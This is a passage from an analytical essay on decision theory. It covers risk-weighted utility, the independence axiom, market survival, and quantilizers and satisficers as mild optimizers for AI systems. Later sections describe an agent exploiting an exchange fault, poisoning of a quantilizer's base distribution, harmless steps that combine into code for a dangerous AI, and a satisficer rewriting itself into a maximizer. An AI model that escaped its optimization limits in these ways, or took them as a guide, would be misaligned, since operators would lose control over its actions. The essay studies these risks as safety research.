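With n flips, the worse of two totals equals their average minus half the gap between them. The average is 50n dollars in expectation. Each extra win is worth $300, so half the gap is $150 times the difference in the number of wins. That difference averages n × C(2n, n)/4ⁿ, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. So the agent values n flips at

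50n − 150n × C(2n, n)/4ⁿ,

which is close to 50n − 85√n when n is large.

| Flips | Expected gain | Value to the agent | Share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 | negative |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | negative |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 | 6% |
| 10 | $500 | $236 | 47% |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,155 | 83% |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $491,537 | 98% |

Thoma's figure of $4,004.56 for a hundred flips seems to be a slip, but it doesn't affect her argument. The first flip is worth −$25 to the agent, but the hundredth adds about $46, close to the $50 that every flip is worth to an expected utility maximizer with the same utilities.

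If the flips come one at a time, the outcome depends on whether the agent is resolute or sophisticated. A resolute agent plans to take all or nearly all of the hundred flips and follows its plan. A sophisticated agent that learns each result before the next flip refuses every one. The last flip is worth −$25 to it whatever has happened before, so it will refuse that flip. The flip before it is then effectively the last, so the agent will refuse that one too, and so on back to the first. It would pay up to $4,155 to somebody who could force it to take all hundred, even though it could take them for free.

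Thoma thinks the agent would also refuse all hundred flips if it learned the results only at the end, because she defines a sophisticated agent as one that treats each choice as if it were the first. But the flips it has already accepted still affect its possible outcomes, even while their results are unknown. An agent that takes them into account will accept the last flip if it has accepted any other, so by backward induction it will accept all hundred.

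### Armstrong's theorem

Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, shows that this happens to many rules besides REU. He fixes a utility function and replaces independence with two weaker conditions. First, if a gamble's standard deviation (how far its results typically fall from their average) is small enough compared with its average, the agent must value the gamble at nearly its average. Second, the agent must never value a gamble at more than its average.

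Suppose such an agent will face n independent gambles, each with the same positive average and with standard deviations below some fixed limit. If n is large enough, it must accept as large a share of them as we like. The proof takes three steps:

1. The average of the total grows in proportion to n, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. For Samuelson's flips, the standard deviation is three times the average for one flip, 30% of it for a hundred, and 3% for 10,000.
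2. By the first condition, the agent therefore values the whole set at more than, say, 99% of its average.
3. If it refused more than 1% of the gambles, the rest would have an average below 99% of the total. By the second condition it would value them at no more than that, so it would rather take the whole set.

The agent with r(p) = p² fits the theorem well, since it values a large number of flips at their average minus about 0.56 standard deviations. Armstrong extends the theorem to gambles with different averages, as long as each average is at least some fixed positive amount. However, he doesn't say how many gambles it takes, and the agent has to judge them all together.

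Armstrong's companion post, *Money pumping*, is relevant to how much an exploiter could take from an agent over a long life. If the agent has circular preferences, the exploiter can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money, because no lottery has to be drawn between trades. If the agent only violates independence, the exploiter has to wait for a draw between two trades and can collect only once per draw.

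### Thoma's argument from a whole life

Thoma uses this kind of convergence to object to Buchak. She assumes that the agent is resolute, as many critics of expected utility theory recommend, and that it should try to choose as it would if it considered all the decisions in its life together. Decision theorists commonly accept the second assumption for single choices, where we leave out details only because we think they wouldn't change what we should choose.

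For an REU maximizer, the details often do change the answer. Thoma imagines choosing between cycling to work, which always gets her there on time, and taking a train that may make her late or leave her time for a coffee. With utilities that match Samuelson's flip and r(p) = p², she should cycle if she plans two days at once, but take the train if she plans three. She should also take the train if she plans two days together with a risky choice of restaurant. No short planning period is a reliable guide to a longer one, so she has to consider her whole life. She should then treat small gambles roughly as an expected utility maximizer would.

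If so, REU theory can't defend Samuelson's colleague, because he would have faced other gambles too, such as the retirement savings he probably held in stocks. Buchak's defenders could let the agent choose how far ahead to plan, or let it abandon its plans. But then the same risk function is compatible with both taking every flip and refusing every flip, so it no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

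Thoma thinks her argument also applies to sophisticated agents that don't know which gamble will be their last, since backward induction has to start from a known last gamble. This seems right if the agent expects its later selves to accept, but if it expects them to refuse, it is again evaluating the present flip alone, which is worth −$25.

Other risks to the agent's wealth can also make it accept the flip, even if the flip is offered only once. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, assume only that the agent prefers one lottery to another if it gives a better chance of reaching every level of wealth. If the agent's wealth is already uncertain by much more than the stakes of the flip, that wealth is about as likely to be just above any given level as just below it. Winning $200 is then more likely to lift it above that level than losing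 $100 is to push it below. Accepting therefore improves the agent's chance of reaching every level, so it must accept, whatever its risk function is.

For Samuelson's flip, their formula requires a standard deviation of about $377 if the other risk has a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with thicker tails. They estimate that $100,000 in an index fund has a standard deviation of $1,000 over one day. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) shows more generally that a strong enough independent risk can make a gamble with a higher average better at every level of wealth.

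People evidently don't count their other risks this way. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of US bank clients with median wealth above $10 million, 71% of whom refused a hypothetical coin flip to win $550 or lose $500. These clients seem to have considered the gamble in isolation, and an agent that treats every gamble that way won't converge on anything.

### When the risks don't average out

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves Thoma's claim about long sequences of different gambles. An REU maximizer with a continuous risk function will prefer whichever of two options has the higher expected utility if enough other risky choices of limited spread follow, though the number needed can be far more than anyone will face.

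In Wilkinson's example, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain, or take a 1% chance of curing 101 people, which cures 1.01 people on average. An agent with r(p) = p² prefers the gamble only after about 320,000 repetitions, not 11 as Wilkinson writes. Over n repetitions, the gamble's average advantage is 0.01n cures, while the deduction for risk is about 5.7√n. The correct number strengthens his argument, since nobody makes that many donations. If the two averages were equal, the agent would always prefer the certain cures, however many times the choice was repeated.

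Averaging over many small gambles also has little effect on how the agent values a single large one. Suppose the agent has accepted 10,000 of Samuelson's flips and is then offered one flip to win $2 million or lose $1 million. On its own, this flip would be worth −$250,000 to the agent. Added to the 10,000 small flips, it still lowers the value of everything the agent holds by about $246,000. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would accept it. Wilkinson points out that we most need the right theory for the largest decisions, such as whether to start a war. Thoma's conclusion is only about small stakes, so it doesn't really conflict with Wilkinson's point. But a machine that looks like an expected utility maximizer in thousands of routine tasks could still choose quite differently in the one that matters most.

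Correlated gambles, which tend to win or lose together, are another exception. If one toss decides all hundred flips, the set is worth −$2,500 to the agent, or −$25 a flip, and adding more flips doesn't change the value per flip. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that one toss decides all the flips and a 90% chance that each is tossed separately. However many flips there are, the agent values them at less than $35.75 each. It still accepts them, but it would pay about $14 a flip to remove the common risk, whereas an expected utility maximizer with linear utility would pay nothing.

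### Growth as a goal

Armstrong's theorem also assumes that gains add. Kendiukhov objects in *On The Independence Axiom* that an investor's gains multiply. Suppose a coin flip multiplies the investor's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, so after a hundred rounds it is more than 130 times the starting amount, but a few enormous winners account for that average. A head and a tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so an investor with fifty of each has about half a percent of the starting amount left.

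Kendiukhov argues that facing many compounding gambles makes an agent care about this typical growth rate instead of the average, but that isn't true of every agent that violates independence. Average wealth grows by 5% per round, while typical wealth shrinks by about 5%. If an agent has r(p) = p² and utility linear in wealth, its valuation follows neither rate. It values a hundred rounds at about a fifth of its starting wealth, and over longer sequences that value shrinks by only about 0.07% per extra round.

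The agent would care about typical growth if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth. Multiplying wealth by a given factor adds a fixed amount to its logarithm, so gains in utility add up again and Armstrong's theorem applies. The agent would then accept nearly all of a long series of gambles that each raise its expected log wealth by at least some fixed amount.

Ergodicity economics, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues, seeks to base decision theory on growth rates. A quantity is ergodic if its average over a long time for one person equals its average over many people at one time. In the coin flip above, wealth isn't ergodic, but the change in its logarithm is. So Peters would have the investor maximize log wealth when gains multiply, and plain wealth when they add. *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* (2021) recounts that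 his paper in *Nature Physics* drew several replies from economists, including one in the same journal by Doctor and colleagues.

An agent that always maximizes expected log wealth satisfies independence, because log wealth is a utility function like any other, although Kendiukhov presents the growth maximizer as an agent that breaks independence and stays safe. The agent also needs no second rule to account for whether gains add or multiply. With $100,000, it values one of Samuelson's flips at about $49.89, so it is almost neutral toward small additive risks. Matt Ford, an economics researcher at Oxford, makes the related objection that much work in ergodicity economics wrongly treats expected utility as applying only to static problems.

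Kendiukhov replies that the growth maximizer switches to maximizing plain wealth when gains add, even for large gambles, so it isn't the same as a log maximizer. This version does depart from expected utility theory, but it is open to exploitation. An agent with $100,000 might be offered a single coin flip that gains it $50,000 or loses it $40,000. It accepts if the gamble is treated as additive and refuses if the gamble is treated as multiplying its wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. The lottery is the same in both cases, so the agent has no single ranking of lotteries over wealth. Anyone who could change how it classifies the gamble could sell it the flip and then charge to take it back. If the classification depends on what happens in later rounds, as a defender could say, then the distribution of final wealth also differs, and a log maximizer would respond to that too.

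### Who survives in a market

Economists have long suggested that irrational investors lose their money and are driven out of markets. Lawrence Blume and David Easley tested this idea in 1992 with a model in which investors repeatedly divide their wealth among risky assets. If everyone saves the same share of their wealth, investors who maximize expected log wealth using the correct probabilities come to dominate. Other expected utility maximizers can lose everything, even to investors with mistaken beliefs whose portfolios happen to be closer to a log maximizer's.

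A small market of this kind has two assets, one that pays only if a fair coin lands heads and one that pays only if it lands tails. The total payout is the same either way. Everyone reinvests all their money each round, and each asset's price is the share of the total spent on it. Suppose some investors overrate heads, so that the heads asset's price is 60%.

- **A log maximizer** puts half its money in each asset and gains about 2% a round in typical growth at the expense of the mistaken investors.
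- **An expected utility maximizer with linear utility** puts everything in tails, which is cheap, and loses it all the first time the coin lands heads.
- **An REU maximizer with linear utility and r(p) = p²** doesn't think the bargain is worth the risk. It puts 60% in heads and 40% in tails, which guarantees that it keeps its share of the total wealth.

So if the total payout is constant, the agent that violates independence survives, and one of the two that satisfy it goes broke. The result can change if the total payout varies. Suppose heads pays out twice as much in total as tails, and log maximizers hold most of the wealth, so that each asset makes up about half of the market's value. The REU maximizer puts a third of its money in heads and two thirds in tails to get the same payout either way. This lowers its growth too much for it to survive, because its wealth typically falls by about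 6% a round relative to a log maximizer's.

Later models let investors decide how much to save. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, studied expected utility maximizers who can trade claims on every possible event, in an economy whose total wealth stays within fixed limits. In these models, investors' attitudes to risk don't determine whether they survive. Among equally patient investors, those with correct beliefs survive, and greater patience can make up for some error in beliefs. If investors can't trade claims on every event, those with correct beliefs may disappear while others survive.

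The results are mixed for investors who aren't expected utility maximizers. In 2008 Scott Condie studied ambiguity-averse investors, who judge each portfolio by the worst of a set of probabilities. When they compete with expected utility maximizers who have correct beliefs, they generally disappear if the economy as a whole is risky but can survive if it isn't. The REU maximizer in the two-asset market follows the same pattern because, with r(p) = p² and two equally likely outcomes, it values a portfolio exactly as an ambiguity-averse investor would if the probability of heads could be anything from 25% to 75%.

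Jaroslav Borovička showed in 2020 that investors who also care about when a risk resolves, and so violate the reduction of compound lotteries, can survive in the market or even take it over despite mistaken beliefs. They may save more than their rivals, or earn more by taking more risk. So departing from expected utility theory doesn't by itself determine whether an investor survives.

These models describe investors who live on their own returns indefinitely, which most artificial agents don't do. A developer may give every agent a new budget for each task and use their scores to decide which ones to keep. If the scores average over many independent tasks, this favours agents that maximize their average score. If the developer runs one round of Samuelson's flip and keeps the top quarter, the selection may favour gamblers, since about half of the agents that flip will have won $200 and those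 that refuse will have won nothing. Neither procedure tests whether agents satisfy independence, so an agent with Allais preferences could pass if it never faced a gamble that revealed them.

The outcome also depends on whether copies of the same agent face the same risks. Suppose a program spends its earnings on more copies of itself, and a coin toss each round multiplies a copy's earnings by 1.5 or 0.6. If each copy gets its own toss, a large population grows by about 5% a round, and programs that refuse the gamble fall behind. If one toss applies to every copy, the population typically shrinks by about 5% a round, and the programs that refuse end up with most of the resources.

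## The quantilizer in single and repeated choices

The agents discussed so far all try to take the option they rank highest, however unusual their ranking, but a quantilizer leaves part of the choice to chance. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in 2015 for AI systems whose utility function leaves out things their operators care about. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

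### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a utility function, a fraction q and a base distribution, which gives each action a probability. The base distribution might reflect how likely a human would be to take each action. The quantilizer then chooses in four steps:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It goes down the ranking, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q. If an action crosses the cutoff, only the part that fits counts.
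3. It discards everything below the cutoff and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1.
4. It draws one action at random from what is left.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes to pick the best action that has a nonzero base probability. For any q, it never takes an action with a base probability of zero, however good that action looks.

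Suppose a trading program has five possible actions, and its base distribution comes from human traders. One action exploits a fault in the exchange. This earns $5,000 but does $100,000 of damage, which the program's utility function doesn't count.

| Action | Profit | Base distribution | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit the fault | $5,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Excellent trade | $500 | 4.99% | 49.9% | 99% |
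| Good trade | $300 | 15% | 50% | 0% |
| Ordinary trade | $100 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Poor trade | −$100 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average profit** | | $90.45 | $404.50 | $545 |
| **Average damage** | | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |

A maximizer would exploit the fault every time. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so once in a thousand choices and earns over four times as much as the human traders.

### Where the guarantee comes from

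The third step never multiplies an action's probability by more than 1/q. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, and Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be a hidden cost of each action, which can be anything as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

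So a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes, on average, at most ten times the hidden cost of its base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. In the trading example the cost reaches this limit, because all the damage comes from the top-ranked action. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. The guarantee has to hold for every possible cost, including one that falls on a single action, so no action can have more than 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within this limit by giving the highest-utility actions as much probability as the limit allows.

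Even for the operators, lowering q helps only up to a point. After we subtract the damage, the human traders in the example make about $80 per choice, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes $304.50, and the one with q = 0.01 loses $455. The best value, q = 0.05, makes $309. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in other methods, where optimizing a stand-in for the true goal helps up to a threshold and then does harm. Under the paper's assumptions, there is at most one such threshold. The operators can't calculate the best q if they don't know the hidden cost.

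*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general argument for stopping short of full maximization. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. In the paper's example of a program that maintains the software for an energy grid, random actions do little harm because the program needs considerable skill even to get a change accepted. This supports using a clumsy base distribution for a quantilizer, but not one based on skilled engineers, who could do serious damage.

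A quantilizer discards low-ranked actions but keeps those at the very top, even if the worst actions are likely to be there. GreaterWrong's *Mild Optimization*, an index of forum posts, lists a 2023 question from Alex Altair about why quantilizers don't discard the top as well. Taylor's guarantee assumes nothing about where the hidden cost falls, so discarding the top would sacrifice utility without improving the guarantee. A designer who knew that the utility function was less accurate at higher values could do better by cutting off the top.

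### When the guarantee is worth little

Ten times the base distribution's cost is still small if that cost is small, but it may not be. Taylor worries that ordinary actions may turn out much better or much worse than they look. Suppose each ordinary action has a hidden effect of plus or minus $1,000, with equal probability. The human traders break even on these effects on average. But a quantilizer with q ≤ 0.5 might select only actions with a bad effect and lose $1,000 every time.

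Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens when hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose they cost at most k on average under the base distribution, and no action has a hidden benefit greater than c. The quantilizer's average hidden loss is then at most

k/q + (1/q − 1)c.

With k = $10, c = $20 and q = 0.1, the limit rises from $100 to $280. Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset large costs in the base distribution's average, and the quantilizer may keep those costs but lose the benefits.

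If hidden benefits have no upper limit but hidden costs do, either the maximizer or the imitator has the best guarantee, so a quantilizer can't beat both. If neither has a limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution guarantees anything. Carey also shows that any strategy that sometimes takes an action outside the base distribution can do arbitrarily badly, which counts against methods that add a reward for imitation to the reward for success.

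It is also hard to check that the base distribution is safe. A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a forum post about agents with uncertain utility functions, points out that measuring an agent's average cost would require running it many times, which would let it take its most dangerous actions. In the trading example, someone who watched 900 human trades would have a 91% chance of never seeing the fault exploited.

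### Early experiments

Tom Everitt and colleagues studied a related agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent explores until it has seen every state, picks at random a state whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Some states show a falsely high reward, such as a shower that a robot mistakes for a highly rewarding place. If 1% of the states are false, their formula puts the threshold at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that the agent's average loss, relative to the best possible result, approaches zero as the share of false states shrinks. Their agent differs from Taylor's in using a fixed reward threshold instead of a fixed fraction of the base distribution.

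Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the reward given to the agent differed from the result the designer wanted:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach a finish line quickly, but the reward was for being further to the right.
- In Hopper, a robot should move forward without falling, but the reward was for leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the player should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the reward was the score alone.

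People produced the demonstrations by playing the games, 901 times for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the flawed reward and trained a neural network to copy the top fraction q, for values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. A whole way of playing the game therefore counts as a single action.

In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximize the flawed reward scored highly on it but did badly at the real task. For example, the car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward until it fell over. The quantilizers did better at the real tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

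Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it outperforms only the maximizers, not imitation. The theory also failed to predict where the method would work. Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the guarantee applies, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score. But the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and the experiments used networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. The experiments show that copying good demonstrations can avoid some gross failures, but they hardly test the mathematics.

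### Two readings of independence

Whether a quantilizer violates the independence axiom depends on why it chooses at random.

On one reading, a quantilizer is an ordinary expected utility maximizer that chooses from a limited set of lotteries. The set contains every distribution over actions that gives each action at most 1/q times its base probability, and the quantilizer picks the one with the highest expected utility. The limit restricts its options without changing its preferences, which are linear in probabilities and therefore satisfy independence.

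*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* contains a result called the Crappy Optimizer Theorem, which extends this reading to many other imperfect optimizers. It considers only the score that a selection process achieves on each utility function, and it requires four things:

1. Adding a constant to the utility function adds the same constant to the score.
2. Multiplying the utility function by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
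3. The score on the sum of two utility functions is never higher than the sum of the scores on each.
4. A utility function that is never positive never gives a positive score.

Any process that meets these conditions scores exactly as well as a maximizer limited to some convex set of lotteries, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. A quantilizer's score, the average utility of the top fraction q, meets all four conditions. The post advises against making too much of the theorem, and a commenter noticed that the fourth condition is always true.

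On the other reading, the agent could choose any lottery but prefers to spread its choice. It scores a lottery μ over actions by

expected utility of μ − ε × (the largest value of μ(a)/D(a)),

where ε is a fixed positive number. The ratio μ(a)/D(a) measures how much more likely the agent is to take an action than the base distribution is. For any given limit on this ratio, the best lottery is a quantilizer's, so the agent with the highest score is a quantilizer for some q.

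This agent violates independence. Suppose two actions, A and B, are each worth $10 and each have a base probability of one half, and that ε is $1. Taking A for sure gives it twice its base probability, so it scores 10 − 2 = $8, as does taking B for sure. Tossing a coin between them matches the base distribution, so it scores 10 − 1 = $9. Under independence, an agent that is indifferent between A and B should also be indifferent between either of them and the coin toss.

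A small change to the example violates the axiom in its strict form. If A is worth $10.20, it scores $8.20 and the agent prefers it to B. Mixing A half and half with itself just gives A, which still scores $8.20. But an equal mix of B and A is the coin toss, which scores 10.10 − 1 = $9.10, so the agent now prefers the mixture containing B.

With a fixed menu and base distribution, the two agents behave identically once ε is set to match q. But if somebody removed the limit, the first would take the best action every time, while the second would go on choosing at random. So a quantilizer's ordinary choices don't show whether it violates independence, though the difference matters a lot if the agent can build a maximizer to act for it.

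### Why an agent might want to choose at random

The penalty in the second agent's score may look arbitrary, but it follows from a particular kind of caution. Suppose the agent knows that its utility function U is wrong and that it can never fix it. It believes only that the error is small where the base distribution usually goes. If V is the true utility function, then

the average of |U(a) − V(a)| under the base distribution is at most ε.

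The agent judges each lottery by its lowest possible expected true utility, given that the average error under the base distribution is at most ε. Errors on rare actions add little to this average, so they can be the largest. For example, if an action has a base probability of 1 in 1,000, its true utility could be as much as 1,000ε below the agent's estimate.

The worst case for a lottery μ puts the whole error on the action whose probability μ has raised by the largest factor relative to D. That action's true utility is then ε/D(a) lower than it seems. The agent takes it with probability μ(a), so its expected loss is ε × μ(a)/D(a), which is the penalty in the score. In the example with two actions, the error could reduce either one from $10 to $8. An agent that takes A for sure could get only $8, but one that tosses a coin would average at least $9.

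*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* credits Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy with this derivation of quantilizers. The post uses the term "infrafunction" for a score that takes the worst case over a convex set of utility functions. An infrafunction is concave, meaning a mixture of two lotteries never scores below the average of their scores.

In the trading example, suppose the agent knows only that the average error is at most $10. The lottery with the best worst case is then the quantilizer with q = 0.05. Its average profit of $509, less a penalty of 20 × $10, leaves $309. The same q was best for the operators because the actual damage averages $10 under the base distribution and falls on the top-ranked action, as in the worst case. If the error fell on other actions, a smaller q could have done better.

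The post's Ball Theorem extends the result to other ways of measuring the error. We can raise the error on each action to some power p, average the results under the base distribution, and take the pth root (the case p = 1 is often written L1). To find the best lottery, we multiply each action's base probability by the (p − 1)th power of the amount by which its utility exceeds some cutoff, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The proof, in *Infrafunctions Proofs*, starts by writing the true utility function as U plus an error within the limit.

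With p = 1, every action above the cutoff has its base probability multiplied by the same number, so the agent is a quantilizer. With p = 2, the multiplier is larger for actions further above the cutoff. If the cutoff in the trading example is $300, the p = 1 agent exploits the fault with probability 0.2% and the p = 2 agent with probability 4.5%. In the limit of large p, the agent assumes that the error is at most ε on every action, and it takes the best action that has any base probability. The penalty is then the same for every lottery, so the agent satisfies independence. On this account, an agent violates independence only if it thinks that errors might be unusually large on unusual actions.

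The most substantial objection in the comments is that the derivation assumes a limit on the average error. The commenter thinks getting such a limit is most of the difficulty. Another commenter dislikes that the design depends on chance and would prefer some other way to stop short of maximizing, but doesn't have one to suggest.

### Buying another draw

A dealer can exploit an agent's preference for choosing at random. Suppose the agent with the two $10 actions applies its score again after every draw. It tosses its coin and gets A, which it now values at $8. The dealer offers to let it toss again for 50 cents. The new toss is worth $8.50 after the fee, so the agent pays, and it will pay again after the next toss. Machina's mother would do the same if she considered only future outcomes.

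An agent with foresight knows that it would accept the dealer's offer. It expects $8.50 if the dealer comes back and $9 if he doesn't, so it will pay up to 50 cents to keep him away, even though it could keep its first draw for free. This is a money pump like those used against Allais choosers and ambiguity-averse people.

A resolute agent keeps its first draw because it compares whole policies. If its policy were to toss again only after getting A, it would have a 75% chance of ending up with B, and the score would fall to $8.50 even before the fee. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* gives a rule for updating the score that makes an agent behave this way by accounting for what it would have done if events had gone differently.

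The dealer has nothing to sell to the agent that merely has a limited set of lotteries, because that agent never prefers a toss between A and B to both A and B, and it gains nothing by drawing again. But it still has to draw, and that costs it money in another way.

### A pointless fee

Suppose somebody asks for a $1 fee and offers nothing in return. The base distribution refuses half the time, perhaps because half the people it imitates don't read the notice. A quantilizer with q = 0.8 ranks refusing first, so refusing takes up 0.5 of the 0.8. Paying takes up the remaining 0.3. The quantilizer therefore pays with probability

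0.3/0.8 = 0.375,

and loses 37.5 cents per round on average. After ten rounds, there is less than a 1% chance that it hasn't paid anything. If q is 0.5 or less, refusing fills the whole top fraction and the quantilizer never pays.

The agent knows about the fee and ranks the options correctly but still pays, like the agent that tossed a coin between $10 and $9. So it can satisfy independence and still lose money to anyone who asks for the fee often enough, whereas an Allais chooser loses money only to someone who arranges a suitable sequence of offers.

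In general, if the base distribution refuses with probability r, the quantilizer pays with probability 1 − r/q, or never if r is at least q. An exploiter can therefore profit by making people less likely to refuse. If a confusing form cuts their refusal rate to 5%, even a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will pay half the time.

The exploiter can also add options to the menu. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. With only two options, to pay or to refuse, such an agent never pays if q = 0.1. If the exploiter instead lists 19 ways to pay the same dollar, such as by card, by cheque or in coins, refusing has a base probability of 1 in 20, and the quantilizer pays half the time. With 99 ways to pay, it pays 90% of the time, whereas a maximizer would always refuse.

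Harmful options are even more dangerous when they look good to the agent. Suppose an attacker plants harmful examples in the data used to learn the base distribution, so that harmful actions make up 1% of that distribution, and the utility function ranks them at the top. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then takes a harmful action 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.01 always does. The guarantee still holds, but only relative to the corrupted base distribution.

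The guarantee does limit the damage from a corrupted utility function. Suppose the attacker can't change the base distribution but can make the quantilizer rank paying the fee above refusing it. With q = 0.8, it then pays with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, the most the guarantee allows. More generally, if a trick would cost the human traders $1 on average, it can't cost a quantilizer with q = 0.1 more than $10 on average, whatever the attacker does to its utility function. A maximizer has no such protection, since an attacker who controls its utility function can determine everything it does.

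### Whole policies and single steps

All of this concerns a single choice. Most agents make many choices, and they can quantilize either by drawing a new action at each step or by ranking whole policies, drawing one from the top fraction q, and following it.

Suppose some harm requires five steps, and the base distribution takes each with probability 10%, independently. The base distribution then completes all five with probability 1 in 100,000. If the utility function ranks each of these steps first, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that makes a new draw at each step takes all five every time. Each step becomes ten times as likely, so the whole sequence becomes 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely. In general, the limit on this increase grows from 1/q for a single draw to (1/q)ⁿ over n steps. A quantilizer with the same q that draws a whole policy once completes the five steps with probability at most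 1 in 10,000.

Taylor's own example shows how harmless steps could add up to something dangerous. A trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and its base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each decision as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. No single decision is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, but together the decisions could encode a dangerous AI, which coin tosses would essentially never produce.

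Such cases depend on how the steps combine. If the steps don't affect one another and the hidden cost of a sequence is the sum of a cost for each step, drawing at each step keeps the total within 1/q times that of the base distribution. The pointless fee is a cost of this kind.

The agent loses much more to the fee if it draws a whole policy than if it draws at each step. Suppose the exploiter asks for $1 a hundred times, and the base distribution refuses each time with probability one half, independently. With q = 0.1, an agent that draws at each step pays nothing, while one that draws a whole policy pays about $41. This is because nearly every policy in the base distribution pays about half the time, and even the best tenth pay nearly as often. For the second agent to refuse every time, q would have to be extremely small.

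But these two agents offer different levels of protection. To keep the probability of any hundred-step sequence within ten times its base probability, an agent that draws at each step would need q = 0.977, since 0.977 to the hundredth power is about 0.1. It would then pay about $49. Taylor's optimality result implies that drawing whole policies is better for the same guarantee.

The result also depends on how each person's choices are correlated. If half the people in the base distribution always refuse and half always pay, then an agent that draws a whole policy with q = 0.1 always refuses. Designers could therefore get a less exploitable agent by learning the base distribution from each person's complete record than by treating every choice as a separate draw, even if the overall refusal rate is the same.

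A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* notes that an agent can carry out a whole-policy draw one step at a time, by drawing each action with the probability it has among the selected policies, given the actions already taken. But the agent still has to know which policies belong in the top fraction, and the commenter thinks a realistic agent would need to avoid working out the consequences of most policies in advance. Quantilizing afresh at each step doesn't produce the same behaviour, as the example of the hundred fees shows, though another commenter wondered whether it would.

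In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy worked out a compromise for environments where the agent moves between a finite number of states and the hidden penalty depends only on which states it visits. Her score subtracts the same penalty as before, but applies it to states instead of actions, using the largest ratio between how often the agent visits a state and how often the base policy does. If future rewards are discounted at a constant rate, the best policy can ignore how the agent reached its current state, and a computer can find it in a reasonable time. However, the method only guards against harmful combinations of steps if the states record them. In Taylor's example, each state would have to include the whole million-bit file, which gives too many states for any computer to list.

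## Satisficers and quantilizers that can build a successor

A quantilizer limits how likely it is to take any given action, but one of those actions might be to build another agent without that limit. A satisficer might do the same, because it accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, and building an agent that maximizes the same utility function will often qualify. These mild optimizers are meant to stop short of the highest-scoring option, so they offer little benefit if they soon hand their work to a maximizer.

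### A satisficer that can rewrite itself

Stuart Armstrong made this argument against satisficers in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer values every paperclip equally and has an expected utility threshold of 9, so it meets the threshold once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips and doesn't need to turn the universe into paperclips.

Suppose a satisficer can rewrite its own code. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. The satisficer therefore expects at least as much utility from a world that contains a maximizer of its utility function as from one that contains a satisficer. If some plan would reach the satisficer's threshold, handing that plan to a maximizer would reach it too. When the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, becoming a maximizer is easier than carrying out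 the plan. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless somebody programs in very good rules against this kind of rewrite. He allows an exception where other agents punish an agent for being a maximizer.

The argument shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximizer, but the satisficer might equally accept staying as it is. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls a satisficer reflectively consistent because it approves of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable because it may also approve of building a maximizer. An agent that only wants paperclips is reflectively stable in that respect, since it only tries to build other agents that want paperclips. The sophisticated chooser with the sealed ticket isn't even reflectively consistent, because it would rather build a resolute agent than another one like itself.

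### Permitted or driven

When several plans reach the threshold, the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which one it follows. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, the choice depends on its search order, and it may well find a short rewrite of itself before a long plan. A tie-breaking rule, such as using the least energy, may or may not favour staying a satisficer.

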